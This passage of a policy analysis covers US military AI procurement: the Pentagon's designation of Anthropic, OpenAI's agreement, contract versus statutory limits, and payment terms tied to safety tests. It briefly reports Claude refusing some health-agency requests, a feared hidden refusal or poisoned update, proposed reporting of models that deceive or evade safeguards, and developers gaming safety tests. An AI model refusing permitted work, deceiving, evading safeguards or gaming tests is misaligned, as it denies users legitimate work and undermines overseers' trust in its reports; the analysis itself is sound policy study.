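The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. His description is much broader than the two uses in the court record. According to RedState, Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude to develop weapons.

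### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was "rushed". Tillipman describes the agreement from the parts that OpenAI published. It lets the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose. For autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies instead of setting separate prohibitions that OpenAI would interpret.

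OpenAI says these references mean the laws and policies "as they exist today". This matters most for autonomous weapons, where the limit comes partly from a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. If the agreement does lock in those versions, loosening the policy later would not loosen the agreement. But OpenAI has not published the full text, so outsiders cannot check how this works or who would enforce it.

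Users and employees objected, and on 2 March Altman posted an amendment on X. It states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

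Tillipman's main concern about the amendment is the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks a model to trace a foreign smuggling network through phone records, and the answer includes profiles of several hundred Americans. The analyst did not set out to monitor them, so the Pentagon could say it had kept to the agreement, even though someone who looked at the result would call it surveillance. Tillipman argues that the parties could close this gap by defining surveillance to include foreseeable side results, or by agreeing how to handle such results.

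Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, thought critics paid too much attention to the wording. He wrote in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI built, which the company calls its safety stack, and how well it could monitor them. The models run only in the cloud, so OpenAI controls access to them. It can also run and update classifiers, which are programs that screen how people use a model, and involve its own staff with security clearances.

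Barak argued that such a system can prevent mass surveillance without being perfect. Watching a whole population takes a huge number of requests, so a filter that misses many of them could still detect the pattern. This reasoning hardly applies to weapons, where one request can be enough to do the harm. Barak thought the weapons limit mattered less in practice, because a drone built to withstand jamming needs a model on board rather than in a distant data centre. He thought OpenAI's models were more likely to help people choose targets one day, and wanted very extensive testing first.

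By OpenAI's account, it kept live control over its models, which Anthropic never had over Claude Gov. If the Pentagon mainly fears that a supplier will interfere during an operation, it accepted the riskier arrangement. Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's terms let the government interpret the limits, whereas Anthropic wanted to interpret them itself.

Neither company has publicly settled what happens if OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. Hegseth's January memo suggests he would expect OpenAI to let the request through. Altman told employees he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected a rival, probably xAI, to promise to do whatever the government wanted. The filters may therefore last only as long as OpenAI's models are good enough for the Pentagon to tolerate the filters.

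### When the government breaks a term

Suppose a contract forbids an agency from using a model to monitor Americans, and the agency does so anyway. The developer has to find out before it can act. Anthropic could not see the military's requests, and in classified work the people who know about a breach may not be free to report it.

Even asking how a model was used can count against its developer. After an overseas military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, an Anthropic executive raised Claude's use in it with a software supplier. Michael listed this among his reasons for calling the company a risk. By then, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the department had used Claude.

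Under a FAR contract, a developer that learns of a breach by the agency must normally keep providing the service and claim money later. Money is a poor remedy for this kind of breach. Unlike a radar maker that did unpaid work, an AI developer may have no loss for a court to measure, since the agency paid for every request. The people the agency monitored are not parties to the contract. The government can also end the contract for its own convenience, so a developer that presses its claim may lose the customer.

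Under an Other Transaction, the developer has only the rights it negotiated. This could leave it better off, since it might obtain a right to inspect usage records, suspend service for one purpose or take a disagreement to an arbitrator. But the Pentagon would have to agree, and since January its starting position has been that contracts should allow any lawful use. Tillipman notes that OpenAI did not disclose which kind of contract it had signed, so outsiders cannot tell which remedies the company has.

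A right to terminate has weaknesses under either kind of contract. The developer can use it only after a breach, and it withdraws the model from every user, including those who did nothing wrong. It may also fail when it matters most. Officials reportedly planned to use government powers to keep Claude until they had a replacement, and Hegseth had already raised the Defense Production Act with Amodei in person.

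A developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator such as Palantir could have a legal claim against Palantir over something the Pentagon did.

Of these tools, only technical controls can prevent a forbidden use. The developer can do this by training the model to refuse, filtering requests or shutting off access. Technical controls are also the tool that the D.C. Circuit counted against Anthropic.

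### The government's reply

The government argues that a supplier able to alter or withdraw a model during an operation is itself a security risk. Commanders trust a model with people's lives, and nobody in the Pentagon can inspect it to see how it will behave. A refusal on principle does as much harm as sabotage to troops who need the system at that moment. Anthropic had announced that it would not support some lawful tasks, and it had shown that it could train a model to refuse. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

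Officials could point to Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025. They could also point to the question about the overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Anthropic would accept similar missions. The government didn't think it was enough to stop buying from the company, because Claude could still reach military systems inside other companies' products. Judge Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing those systems one by one. The government's position rests on the argument from democratic authority, that operational control belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company.

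Part of this case failed in court. Michael declared on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot access, change or disable a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

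Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates. But Anthropic can update a deployed Claude model only by supplying a complete replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it.

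Those tests cannot rule out a hidden refusal in a situation nobody thought to try, so the worry about later versions is legitimate, but it applies to every developer. Judge Lin recorded the government's concession that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its limits openly. The government can fairly treat that as evidence of what Anthropic might do, but doing so also gives the next developer a reason to keep quiet about its own limits, which would leave the Pentagon knowing less about what it buys.

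The government's behaviour fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. Michael was still close to a deal after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. By mid-April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited.

The reply does show that limits on live operations should not depend on a private company. Commanders cannot plan around a decision that a supplier may make later, and voters cannot remove the people who make it. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to hire several suppliers or to do without Anthropic, and it could have done either with its ordinary buying powers. But it is not a reason to oppose limits set by law, because soldiers already operate under such limits and commanders know them before an operation begins.

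### What a statute would supply

Tillipman calls the current American approach "regulation by contract". Companies and officials negotiate the rules for military AI one deal at a time, in agreements designed for purchasing. The administration is also removing purchasing rules that no statute requires, so more depends on what each company can negotiate. She argues that these agreements lack the public deliberation, democratic accountability and permanence that statutes provide.

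A contract also binds only those who signed it, while a statute could bind every agency, whichever model it used, even one the government had trained itself. xAI could not then win business by offering to drop a limit that OpenAI wanted to keep. Developers that care about a limit should welcome this, because they would no longer lose customers by insisting on it.

A statute would also be harder to change. Altman announced OpenAI's surveillance term in a post on X after a user boycott, and OpenAI and the Pentagon could weaken it just as quickly. The Pentagon can revise its own policy on autonomous weapons, but not an act of Congress. Legislators could also define domestic surveillance in public, including whether it covers data that an agency collects by accident or buys from a broker. Barak reads OpenAI's agreement as covering purchased data, but his reading does not bind the Pentagon.

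The largest difference between a contractual limit and a statutory one is who can enforce it. Under a contract, only the supplier has a claim. A statute could let the people whom an agency monitored go to court, require reports to Congress or give inspectors access to classified usage records. Tillipman points out that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act already bind the government whatever its contracts say. But Amodei described a gap in existing law, which was written before AI existed and permits new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible.

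Congress may take years to fill that gap, or may permit more than Anthropic would. Until Congress acts, a developer's limit may be the only one. This is the best argument for letting developers keep limits until then, even for someone who accepts that developers are the wrong people to set them.

The executive is also usually the first to interpret a statute. Hegseth relied on two supply chain laws that Congress had passed to guard against sabotage. One court rejected his reading almost six months later, and another accepted it. Neither court had to decide whether the two uses that Anthropic refused would be lawful.

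Secrecy is another obstacle, because people cannot sue over surveillance they have not discovered. Barak observed that the public might never have learned of the NSA's earlier overreach without Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked its files. A law on AI surveillance would therefore need to specify who keeps records of what agencies ask their models and who outside those agencies may read them.

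## The case for making safety evidence a condition of sale

No federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before selling it, and the early-access scheme in the executive order of 2 June 2026 is voluntary. A bill to make government reviews compulsory, the American AI Security Act, reached the House only on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Supporters of the third view would not wait for the bill, because the government already decides what it will pay for and so can ask for test results now, starting with the companies whose models it uses most.

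A requirement to provide safety evidence binds only the seller, so people who want contracts to allow any lawful use can support it too. Tillipman considers contracts a poor way to restrain agencies but thinks they work much better on suppliers. Her *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) calls this use of contracts "highly effective at conscripting the market", because the government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls who may sell to it, a combination of powers that no ordinary customer has.

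### Choosing between sellers

The bluntest tool is a pass-or-fail entry requirement, under which a company that cannot produce the evidence cannot win the contract, however good its model is. *Artificial Intelligence Functional Bill of Materials* (Bynum, 2026) proposed one for the Pentagon. The department could not sign, renew or extend a contract for anything that uses AI until the contractor had submitted a bill of materials, a list of what the system contains. Officers could apply this rule easily because they would only have to check that the document had been submitted, but for the same reason it may reveal little about how the model behaves. Requiring companies to pass a demanding test would reveal more, but officials would be tempted to waive the requirement for a supplier they badly wanted.

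A buyer can instead give safety evidence a share of the points when it compares bids. If the evidence counts for 20 points out of 100 and two bidders are equal on everything else, the one with better test results wins, and the loser has a reason to test more before the next competition. Tillipman thinks such an advantage often changes behaviour more at first than a formal minimum does, because companies start to compete on it before anyone announces a mandate. The agency can turn it into a minimum later. But points matter only if a company loses something by scoring low. A buyer that signs up eight suppliers at once, as the Pentagon did in May 2026, can use scores only to decide which of them gets the most work.

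### Testing what the government pays for

Entry requirements and scores apply before the contract starts, while an acceptance test applies when the product arrives. The buyer does not accept or pay for the product until it passes. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) recommends running such tests on realistic scenarios with the people who will use the system. Its example is case-handling software that must let an official override every AI recommendation and must record both the recommendation and the final decision. A tester can check this in an afternoon. An acceptance test is much harder to write for a model that people will use for thousands of different tasks, so the buyer has to test for the few failures that matter most to it.

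Because developers replace their models often, the contract also has to require retesting at each update. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that buyers also require approval before updates and guarantees of stable behaviour for critical functions. The parties must first agree on what counts as an update. A newly trained model obviously does. Changes to the filters, or to the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, can also alter its answers, though the developer may regard them as routine maintenance. One solution is to run a full test for new models and a short automated test for all other changes.

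Some faults will get past any test, and a duty to report incidents helps the buyer learn of them. The definition of an incident largely determines which faults the buyer hears about. A proposed Pentagon scheme, described in the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, would cover cases in which an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside its approved guardrails or performs materially worse. Covering foreseeable harm brings in near misses, which are usually more common than accidents and let the buyer learn with less harm done.

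Audit access lets the buyer check the seller's account against the seller's own records. Officials might read the developer's internal test results, including failed tests, or look at logs of what the model did on government systems. The developer need not hand over the model itself. White House guidance of December 2025 on buying language models allows agencies to ask for information about model evaluations but advises them not to demand model weights, according to ExecutiveGov. A developer has good reason to guard its weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model, but it has less reason to hide a failed test from a customer.

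### Making a false promise expensive

A buyer cannot check everything, so it also asks the seller to certify that its statements are true. The False Claims Act makes that certification enforceable. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and an employee who knows about it can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. Letting employees sue is particularly useful for frontier AI because the developer's employees are the people most likely to know about a suppressed test result.

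The certificate must make a factual statement that a court can check, such as "We ran these 14 tests on this version and have attached every result", rather than offer an opinion such as "The model is safe". A false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material, and that regularly paying despite known violations is strong evidence that it is not. An agency that keeps paying for versions it knows have failed therefore weakens its own legal case against the contractor.

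A Senate proposal of July 2025 would have the Pentagon create a standard certificate for AI suppliers. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), penalties for false certification would include exclusion from future contracts and termination for default. The department could waive the requirement when national security demands it, provided that Congress is notified within 15 days.

When the government buys from an integrator, these duties reach the model's developer only through a flow-down clause, which requires the seller to impose the same duties on its suppliers. Tillipman points out that integrators have a reason to do this even if the contract does not require it, since a developer's failure could make the integrator's own certificate false. Their bargaining power determines how much they can get developers to accept, and a small software firm has far less of it than Palantir.

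All these terms depend on the buyer being able to reject a model. If only one model can do the job, officials will find a reason to excuse a failed test. A second supplier makes rejection practical only if its model already runs on the same network, with access to the same data and some staff who know how to use it. The Pentagon's slow move away from Anthropic showed that having other companies on an approved list is not enough. The buyer pays for this spare capacity every month, whether or not it is needed.

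### How optional schemes became the price of entry

Citing earlier purchasing rules, Tillipman expects agencies to impose conditions like these whether or not Congress acts. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, for example, requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Companies that wanted federal business had to document that their products were accessible, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Building one accessible product was also cheaper than keeping a separate version for the government, so the rule affected commercial products even though it never regulated the commercial market.

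The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets a common security baseline for cloud services, so that each agency does not have to repeat the whole analysis. It began as guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. In practice, cloud companies soon needed FedRAMP authorisation to sell to the government, and Congress later wrote the program into law.

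The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) followed a similar path with defence contractors. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on protecting sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon now enforces it through a contract clause. Contractors lobbied against it for years, which delayed and narrowed it but did not stop it.

CMMC also shows the risk of relying on suppliers' promises. At first, suppliers simply attested that they met the security rules. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) describes a 2019 audit that found nine contractors missing many required controls, including some of the most basic. The Pentagon then created three levels of assurance: a supplier's own assessment, a government review of its security plans, and an on-site inspection. It also proposed checking most suppliers before they could win a contract. After suppliers and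 agencies objected, the number due for an audit fell from 221,286 to 78,085.

These precedents are good evidence that a purchasing preference can become a requirement without a general law, but weaker evidence that the requirement will make AI models safer. An inspector can check whether a company encrypts its files or whether a blind person can use a website, because people broadly agree on what a good result looks like. Nobody has a comparable list of controls that would make a frontier model safe. If a standard becomes fixed too early, suppliers may spend years documenting controls that do little for safety.

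### The Biden memo and what replaced it

The Biden administration made the first attempt at a government-wide rule for buying AI responsibly. OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, came out on 24 September. Agencies had until 1 November to identify contracts behind any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and until 1 December to bring those contracts into line with the administration's risk rules. For other AI purchases, the memo applied to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, 180 days after its publication.

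The Trump administration rescinded M-24-18 on 3 April 2025. The memo had applied to most new purchases for 11 days, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the approach works.

In 2025, OMB replaced M-24-18 with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), which puts more weight on competition and American products. The new memo still tells agencies to seek demonstrations and tests before award, "where practicable", in conditions close to those in which they will use the system. Like M-24-18, it also tells them to avoid depending on one vendor. Neither memo covers intelligence agencies or AI that forms part of a national security system, such as a network for military operations, so both leave out many of the uses for which a faulty model could do the most harm.

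The Trump administration set firmer conditions on truthfulness and political neutrality. Since 11 December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) has required every new order for a language model to include terms on both. Agencies must decide which of the transparency duties are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires in December 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

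The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May 2026, is the most detailed civilian example. It requires AI systems to be tested for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness before they go into use. Sellers must disclose material updates to the model. The attached clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, and breaking it can end the contract. The letter exempts national security systems and, for now, the contractors that operate the department's laboratories.

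Most of the terms required for the third view are therefore already in use, though mainly to enforce neutrality. An agency could add tests for dangerous behaviour without inventing a new kind of contract. But an administration can also easily change what it asks for, because none of these memos needed a vote in Congress.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

On 29 September 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would put some of these duties into law for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) and *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describe its main provisions.

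The bill covers companies that meet two tests. A company must have, or be seeking, Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. It must also either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting its affiliates, or use a model from a company that did. The bill would therefore cover integrators, such as a large defence contractor that has never trained a frontier model but builds one into its products, if their AI contracts were big enough.

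Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Defense would have to issue regulations on what these companies must disclose. The disclosures would cover how they vet staff, who can access the model weights, how they guard against theft, tampering and supply-chain weaknesses, and any known or suspected security incidents. Vincent also lists past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted autonomously without prompting or behaved in other "concerning" ways, which are closer to AI safety.

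Companies would submit all this with a bid and then certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate and complete. A two-year agreement would require about eight certificates. Developers release new models every few months, so a company would rarely release more than one between certificates.

Urgent matters would have shorter deadlines. A company would have to report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. Once it discovers that a vulnerability or a model's worrying behaviour is material, the company would have seven days to report it. After receiving a report of an acute risk, the Secretary would have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both chambers.

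A company can delay its seven-day deadline by taking its time to decide whether a problem is material. Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, the June bill on which the new one builds, was stricter because its deadline also applied to behaviour that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". Its examples included deception, evasion of safeguards and a marked increase in a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The June bill required a reporting clause in new contracts from 30 days after enactment, and in existing contracts within 90 days.

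Under the June bill, a developer would have had to send initial reports of its model's faults to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who also negotiates with developers and wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic. The Secretary would then have passed the reports to others, including the contracting officer, who can act on them under the contract.

Banks and Gillibrand have different reasons for supporting the new bill. Banks is mainly worried about spies. In an October letter to Hegseth and the OMB director, he warned that a malicious employee could steal model weights or plant a hidden flaw, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". A focus on security against China can attract Republican votes that AI safety alone might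 not, but it also means most of the disclosures concern people and computers, and model behaviour is one item on the list.

As described, the bill requires companies to report what they know but not to investigate further. It sets no test and ties no payment to a result. A developer that looks hard for deceptive behaviour will have more to report than one that hardly looks, and may seem the riskier supplier. Gillibrand's June bill would have partly addressed this by requiring the Pentagon to complete realistic tests before using AI for purposes such as lethal targeting, and requiring an official at under secretary level or above to confirm in writing that the tests were done. A reporting duty works much better alongside such a testing duty.

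The bill is still with the Senate Armed Services Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Proposals like this more often become law as part of the annual defence authorisation act, but that act is also late. The Senate failed to open debate on its version on 14 July. The House passed its own on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, including a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

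In June, Jackson (2026) proposed a weaker alternative in the House, *Insider Threat Risk Assessment and Voluntary Guidance for Certain Artificial Intelligence Contractors*. The Pentagon would issue security guidance to AI contractors, but the proposal stated that nothing in it would require them to adopt any safeguard. By Tillipman's account of how such schemes develop, the guidance could still eventually become a requirement, but only if contracting officers started asking bidders whether they followed it.

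### European clauses and an IEEE standard

Public bodies in the EU can attach ready-made AI clauses to their ordinary contracts. A group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission published these model clauses in 2023 and revised them in March 2025, after the EU's AI Act had become law. The full version is for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets public benefits, and a lighter version is for other systems. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, test the system before delivery, document it, keep logs, make human oversight possible and cooperate with audits.

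The clauses are voluntary, and they leave payment, acceptance and liability to the main contract. A buyer who attached them without changing anything else might still have to pay in full for a system that failed to meet their safety requirements. The clauses also closely follow the AI Act, which does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry could still copy the wording for those systems.

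IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers what the buyer does more than what the seller does. It guides officials through defining the problem, assessing the vendor and its product, negotiating the contract and monitoring the system afterwards. This helps officials who do not know what could go wrong, which contract clauses cannot do because those officials will not know which clause to use. The standard is more useful to a team that has not yet decided what to buy than the EU clauses, which better serve a lawyer with a draft contract.

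Neither document gives a score that a frontier model must reach, so an agency using both would still have to choose its tests. Abbasi and colleagues propose connecting the two by turning a principle into a requirement, and then turning the requirement into a mandatory term, a criterion for comparing bids or a condition of acceptance. They have not yet tried this on a real purchase.

### A $200 million subscription

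A hypothetical purchase shows how payment terms can change what a seller does. Suppose the Pentagon signs a two-year, $200 million agreement with a developer and pays in eight quarterly instalments of $25 million. At the start of the fourth quarter, the developer has a new version ready. Testing it for the military's uses and fixing the problems found would cost $1 million. Assume this work would cut the new version's chance of failing a government test from 40% to 10%.

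Under a flat subscription, the developer receives $25 million whatever the new version does. The extra testing costs it $1 million and brings in no additional revenue during the agreement. The contract gives the developer no reason to do this testing, though it may do so to protect its reputation or win a renewal.

Now suppose the Pentagon withholds $5 million of each instalment until the version in use passes the government's test, and a failed version takes one quarter to repair. If the developer then receives the full $5 million, a failure only delays the payment by three months, which costs the developer about $125,000 at an interest rate of 10% a year. Cutting the risk of failure by 30 percentage points would save $37,500 on average, so a developer that considered only this agreement would still skip the $1 million of testing.

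The result changes if the developer permanently loses the $5 million in any quarter when its current version has not passed. The same reduction in risk is then worth $1.5 million, which is more than the testing costs. With these figures, the amount at stake must exceed about $3.3 million a quarter, or 13% of the instalment, for testing to pay for itself.

But the developer can also leave the old version in place. That version has already passed, so the developer collects the full $25 million while the Pentagon goes without the newer model. To prevent this, the contract can require the developer to submit its newest model for testing within 30 days of public release, or lose the $5 million for that quarter. The table gives the developer's average income for the quarter under each arrangement, after the cost of testing.

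| Developer's choice | Flat subscription | $5m paid late after a failure | $5m lost after a failure | $5m lost after a failure or if it does not submit the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the new version without extra testing | $25.0m | $24.95m | $23.0m | $23.0m |
| Test and repair it first | $24.0m | $23.99m | $23.5m | $23.5m |
| Keep the old version | $25.0m | $25.0m | $25.0m | $20.0m |

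The last column is the only one in which the developer earns most by doing what the buyer wants. The old version can stay in use while the government tests the new one, so users lose some speed but their service isn't interrupted.

The government needs a deadline too. If the government's testers take three months, the developer loses money through no fault of its own, and soldiers wait needlessly. The contract could release the $5 million if the testers have not reported within, say, 15 working days. Similarly, the American AI Security Act gives the government 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of another 30, and lets the developer deploy it if the government misses the deadline.

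Even if the arrangement works as designed, holding back $5 million will not make a developer with billions in commercial revenue postpone a worldwide launch, so the money affects which version the Pentagon receives but has little influence on what everyone else gets. Frequent updates raise the cost of testing while the sum held back stays the same, which is another reason for shorter tests of small changes. Someone other than the program manager should have the power to waive the test, because the manager's bonus may depend on early delivery.

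### Where the conditions could fail

When an agency pays a developer for passing a safety test, it rewards passing whether or not the model is safer. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without fixing the underlying fault, and the temptation grows with the amount of money that depends on the result. Tillipman accepts that a published set of prompts and scoring rules would be gamed almost at once, and defends keeping the test questions secret. Testers can also change the questions for each version and draw them from the agency's own work. If an incident later shows that a model fails at something it was tested on and passed, the contract can require a new test and let the agency withhold the next payment. These measures make gaming harder, but developers still have a financial incentive to try it.

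Another objection is that few agencies have the staff, computers or access to secret threat information needed to examine a frontier model. Tillipman proposes a central assessment that every agency can use, like the one FedRAMP provides for cloud services. One candidate to run it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. A central test can check whether a model ignores instructions or helps people build weapons. Each agency would still have to run a smaller test of how well the model does that agency's own work, such as summarising patient records in a hospital system.

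Private assessors could do some of the safety reviews. Schoemaker recommends using them to make up for the shortage of government specialists, provided that officials make the final decision. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, doubts that they can replace government reviews, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. His objection is strongest for classified uses, since a company without clearances can still check how a model handles ordinary office work.

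Small firms have the best reason to complain about cost. Under the CMMC rule that Schoemaker examined, a company pays about $14,300 a year to assess its own compliance, or about $37,000 for an outside assessment with certification. Neither figure includes the security measures themselves. The $22,700 difference would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but it could keep a ten-person firm from bidding. Schoemaker would reserve audits for the systems with the most serious risks. The $100 million threshold in the Banks-Gillibrand bill is a simpler way to protect small firms, but it also exempts small contracts for dangerous uses.

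Assigning each duty to the company able to carry it out would help more, and a flow-down clause does not do this when the integrator is small. The government could test the model once, publish a list of the versions that passed and let every integrator rely on the result. The integrator would be responsible for what it added, such as the software that connects the model to an agency's files.

Tillipman worries most about a standard that nobody outside the government can see. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test and an undisclosed threshold. The designation is a warning about a model's capabilities, not an endorsement, but contracting officers may start to treat participation in the process as a credential. A company could then lose business because of a judgment it cannot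 see, and an ordinary challenge to the award might never lead to a review of the underlying test.

She would publish the method, let accredited assessors apply it and keep only the details of threats in a classified annex. The $200 million agreement could separate open and secret information in the same way. The developer would know which kinds of failure the testers look for, the passing score and how to appeal, but would not see the questions. Without that much openness, a developer that fails cannot tell what to repair, nor can Congress tell whether the government is withholding money because of a safety fault or a dispute with the company.

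## Does a contractor earn more by testing less?

The case for making safety evidence a condition of sale depends heavily on whether contractors earn more by testing less. If companies already lose money on the faults they miss, they have a reason to look for them, and withholding payment until they show test results mostly adds delay. The case for buying fast also depends on contractors' incentives. The Department of War wants less oversight of testing and more self-certification by "mature vendors", which is safe only if those vendors gain by finding their own faults. The case for limits the buyer cannot waive hardly depends on these incentives, because an agency could use even a thoroughly tested model for mass surveillance.

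Contractors have the most freedom in developmental testing, because they run much of it themselves and a program manager near the end of a posting may accept the results without repeating the tests. They have less control over the operational tests that come later, because federal law bars contractor employees who worked on a system from running them, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*.

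### Hidden information and hidden effort

A contractor usually knows better than the government how hard a job is, which economists call hidden information. It also knows how hard it is trying, which they call hidden effort. Laffont and Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation*, combine the two in a simple equation:

C = β − e

Here C is the final cost, β is what the job would cost if the company made no special effort to save money, and e is what that effort saves. An auditor can measure C, but a $100 million bill could come from a hard job done efficiently or an easy job done inefficiently.

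A fixed price encourages a company to cut costs because it keeps every dollar it saves. But the government has to set the price high enough for a company facing a hard job to accept, so a company with an easy job gets a windfall. Cost reimbursement removes the windfall and most of the reason to save. Laffont and Tirole propose offering a choice of contracts. A company that knows the job is easy will pick the fixed price, while one that expects a hard job will accept a lower profit if the government shares its costs.

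But a company can lower C by skipping a test as well as by working efficiently. Laffont and Tirole find that strong rewards for low cost tend to reduce quality when the buyer can judge quality only by using the product. The seller's main reason to maintain quality is then the hope of future sales. If that hope is weak, the buyer should reward cost savings less.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) reach a similar result in *The Proper Scope of Government*, which compares private and public prisons. Suppose a step saves c dollars and does b dollars of damage to quality. The public gains only if c > b. A fixed-price contractor keeps c and bears none of b, unless the contract describes the lost quality clearly enough for a court to enforce. A prison company might therefore hire fewer guards or train them less. A radar maker could similarly test only in mild weather if the contract didn't specify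 the weather conditions.

In the same model, private companies also have a stronger reason than public employees to invent improvements, because they can charge for them. The danger is greatest when a fixed price covers a product whose quality is hard to define, such as a general-purpose AI model.

### When testing pays

An example with invented figures shows how the contract can change a seller's decision. Suppose a company is building a radar for a fixed price, and a test campaign would cost it $5 million. The radar has a 30% chance of having a serious fault. The campaign would certainly find the fault, and repairing it before delivery would cost $20 million. If the company repairs whatever it finds, testing costs it $5 million plus 30% of $20 million, or $11 million on average.

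Without a warranty, the company pays nothing for a fault that appears after delivery, so it saves $11 million on average by not testing. It can do this without lying if the contract didn't require the test.

Suppose the company must pay $60 million for a fault found in service, and that users have an 80% chance of discovering a fault if there is one. Not testing then costs the company 0.3 × 0.8 × $60 million, or $14.4 million on average. Testing costs $11 million, which is $3.4 million less, so the company tests. It will probably charge more for the radar to cover the $11 million, but the government still gains if it would otherwise have paid the $14.4 million itself.

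This result depends on users finding the fault. If the chance of discovery falls below about 61%, the company earns more by not testing. A short warranty could make discovery that unlikely, as could keeping a weapon in storage until a war.

Rare faults are a harder problem. If the chance of a fault is 1% instead of 30%, testing costs about $5.2 million on average, and the company will test only if the penalty exceeds $650 million. Many companies could not pay that much, and those that could might refuse the contract. A warranty therefore works well for common faults that users notice but poorly for rare failures that could kill people, so the buyer has to specify the test for those.

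Under cost reimbursement, the government repays the $5 million for testing and the $20 million for repair. Testing can still cost the company money, because a bad result could lead the government to cancel the program. Suppose the company expects to earn $100 million from later production. If a test finds the fault during development, there is a 25% chance that the government cancels, because it has spent little and can still choose another design. Testing then costs the company an average of 0.3 × 0.25 × $100 million, or $7.5 million.

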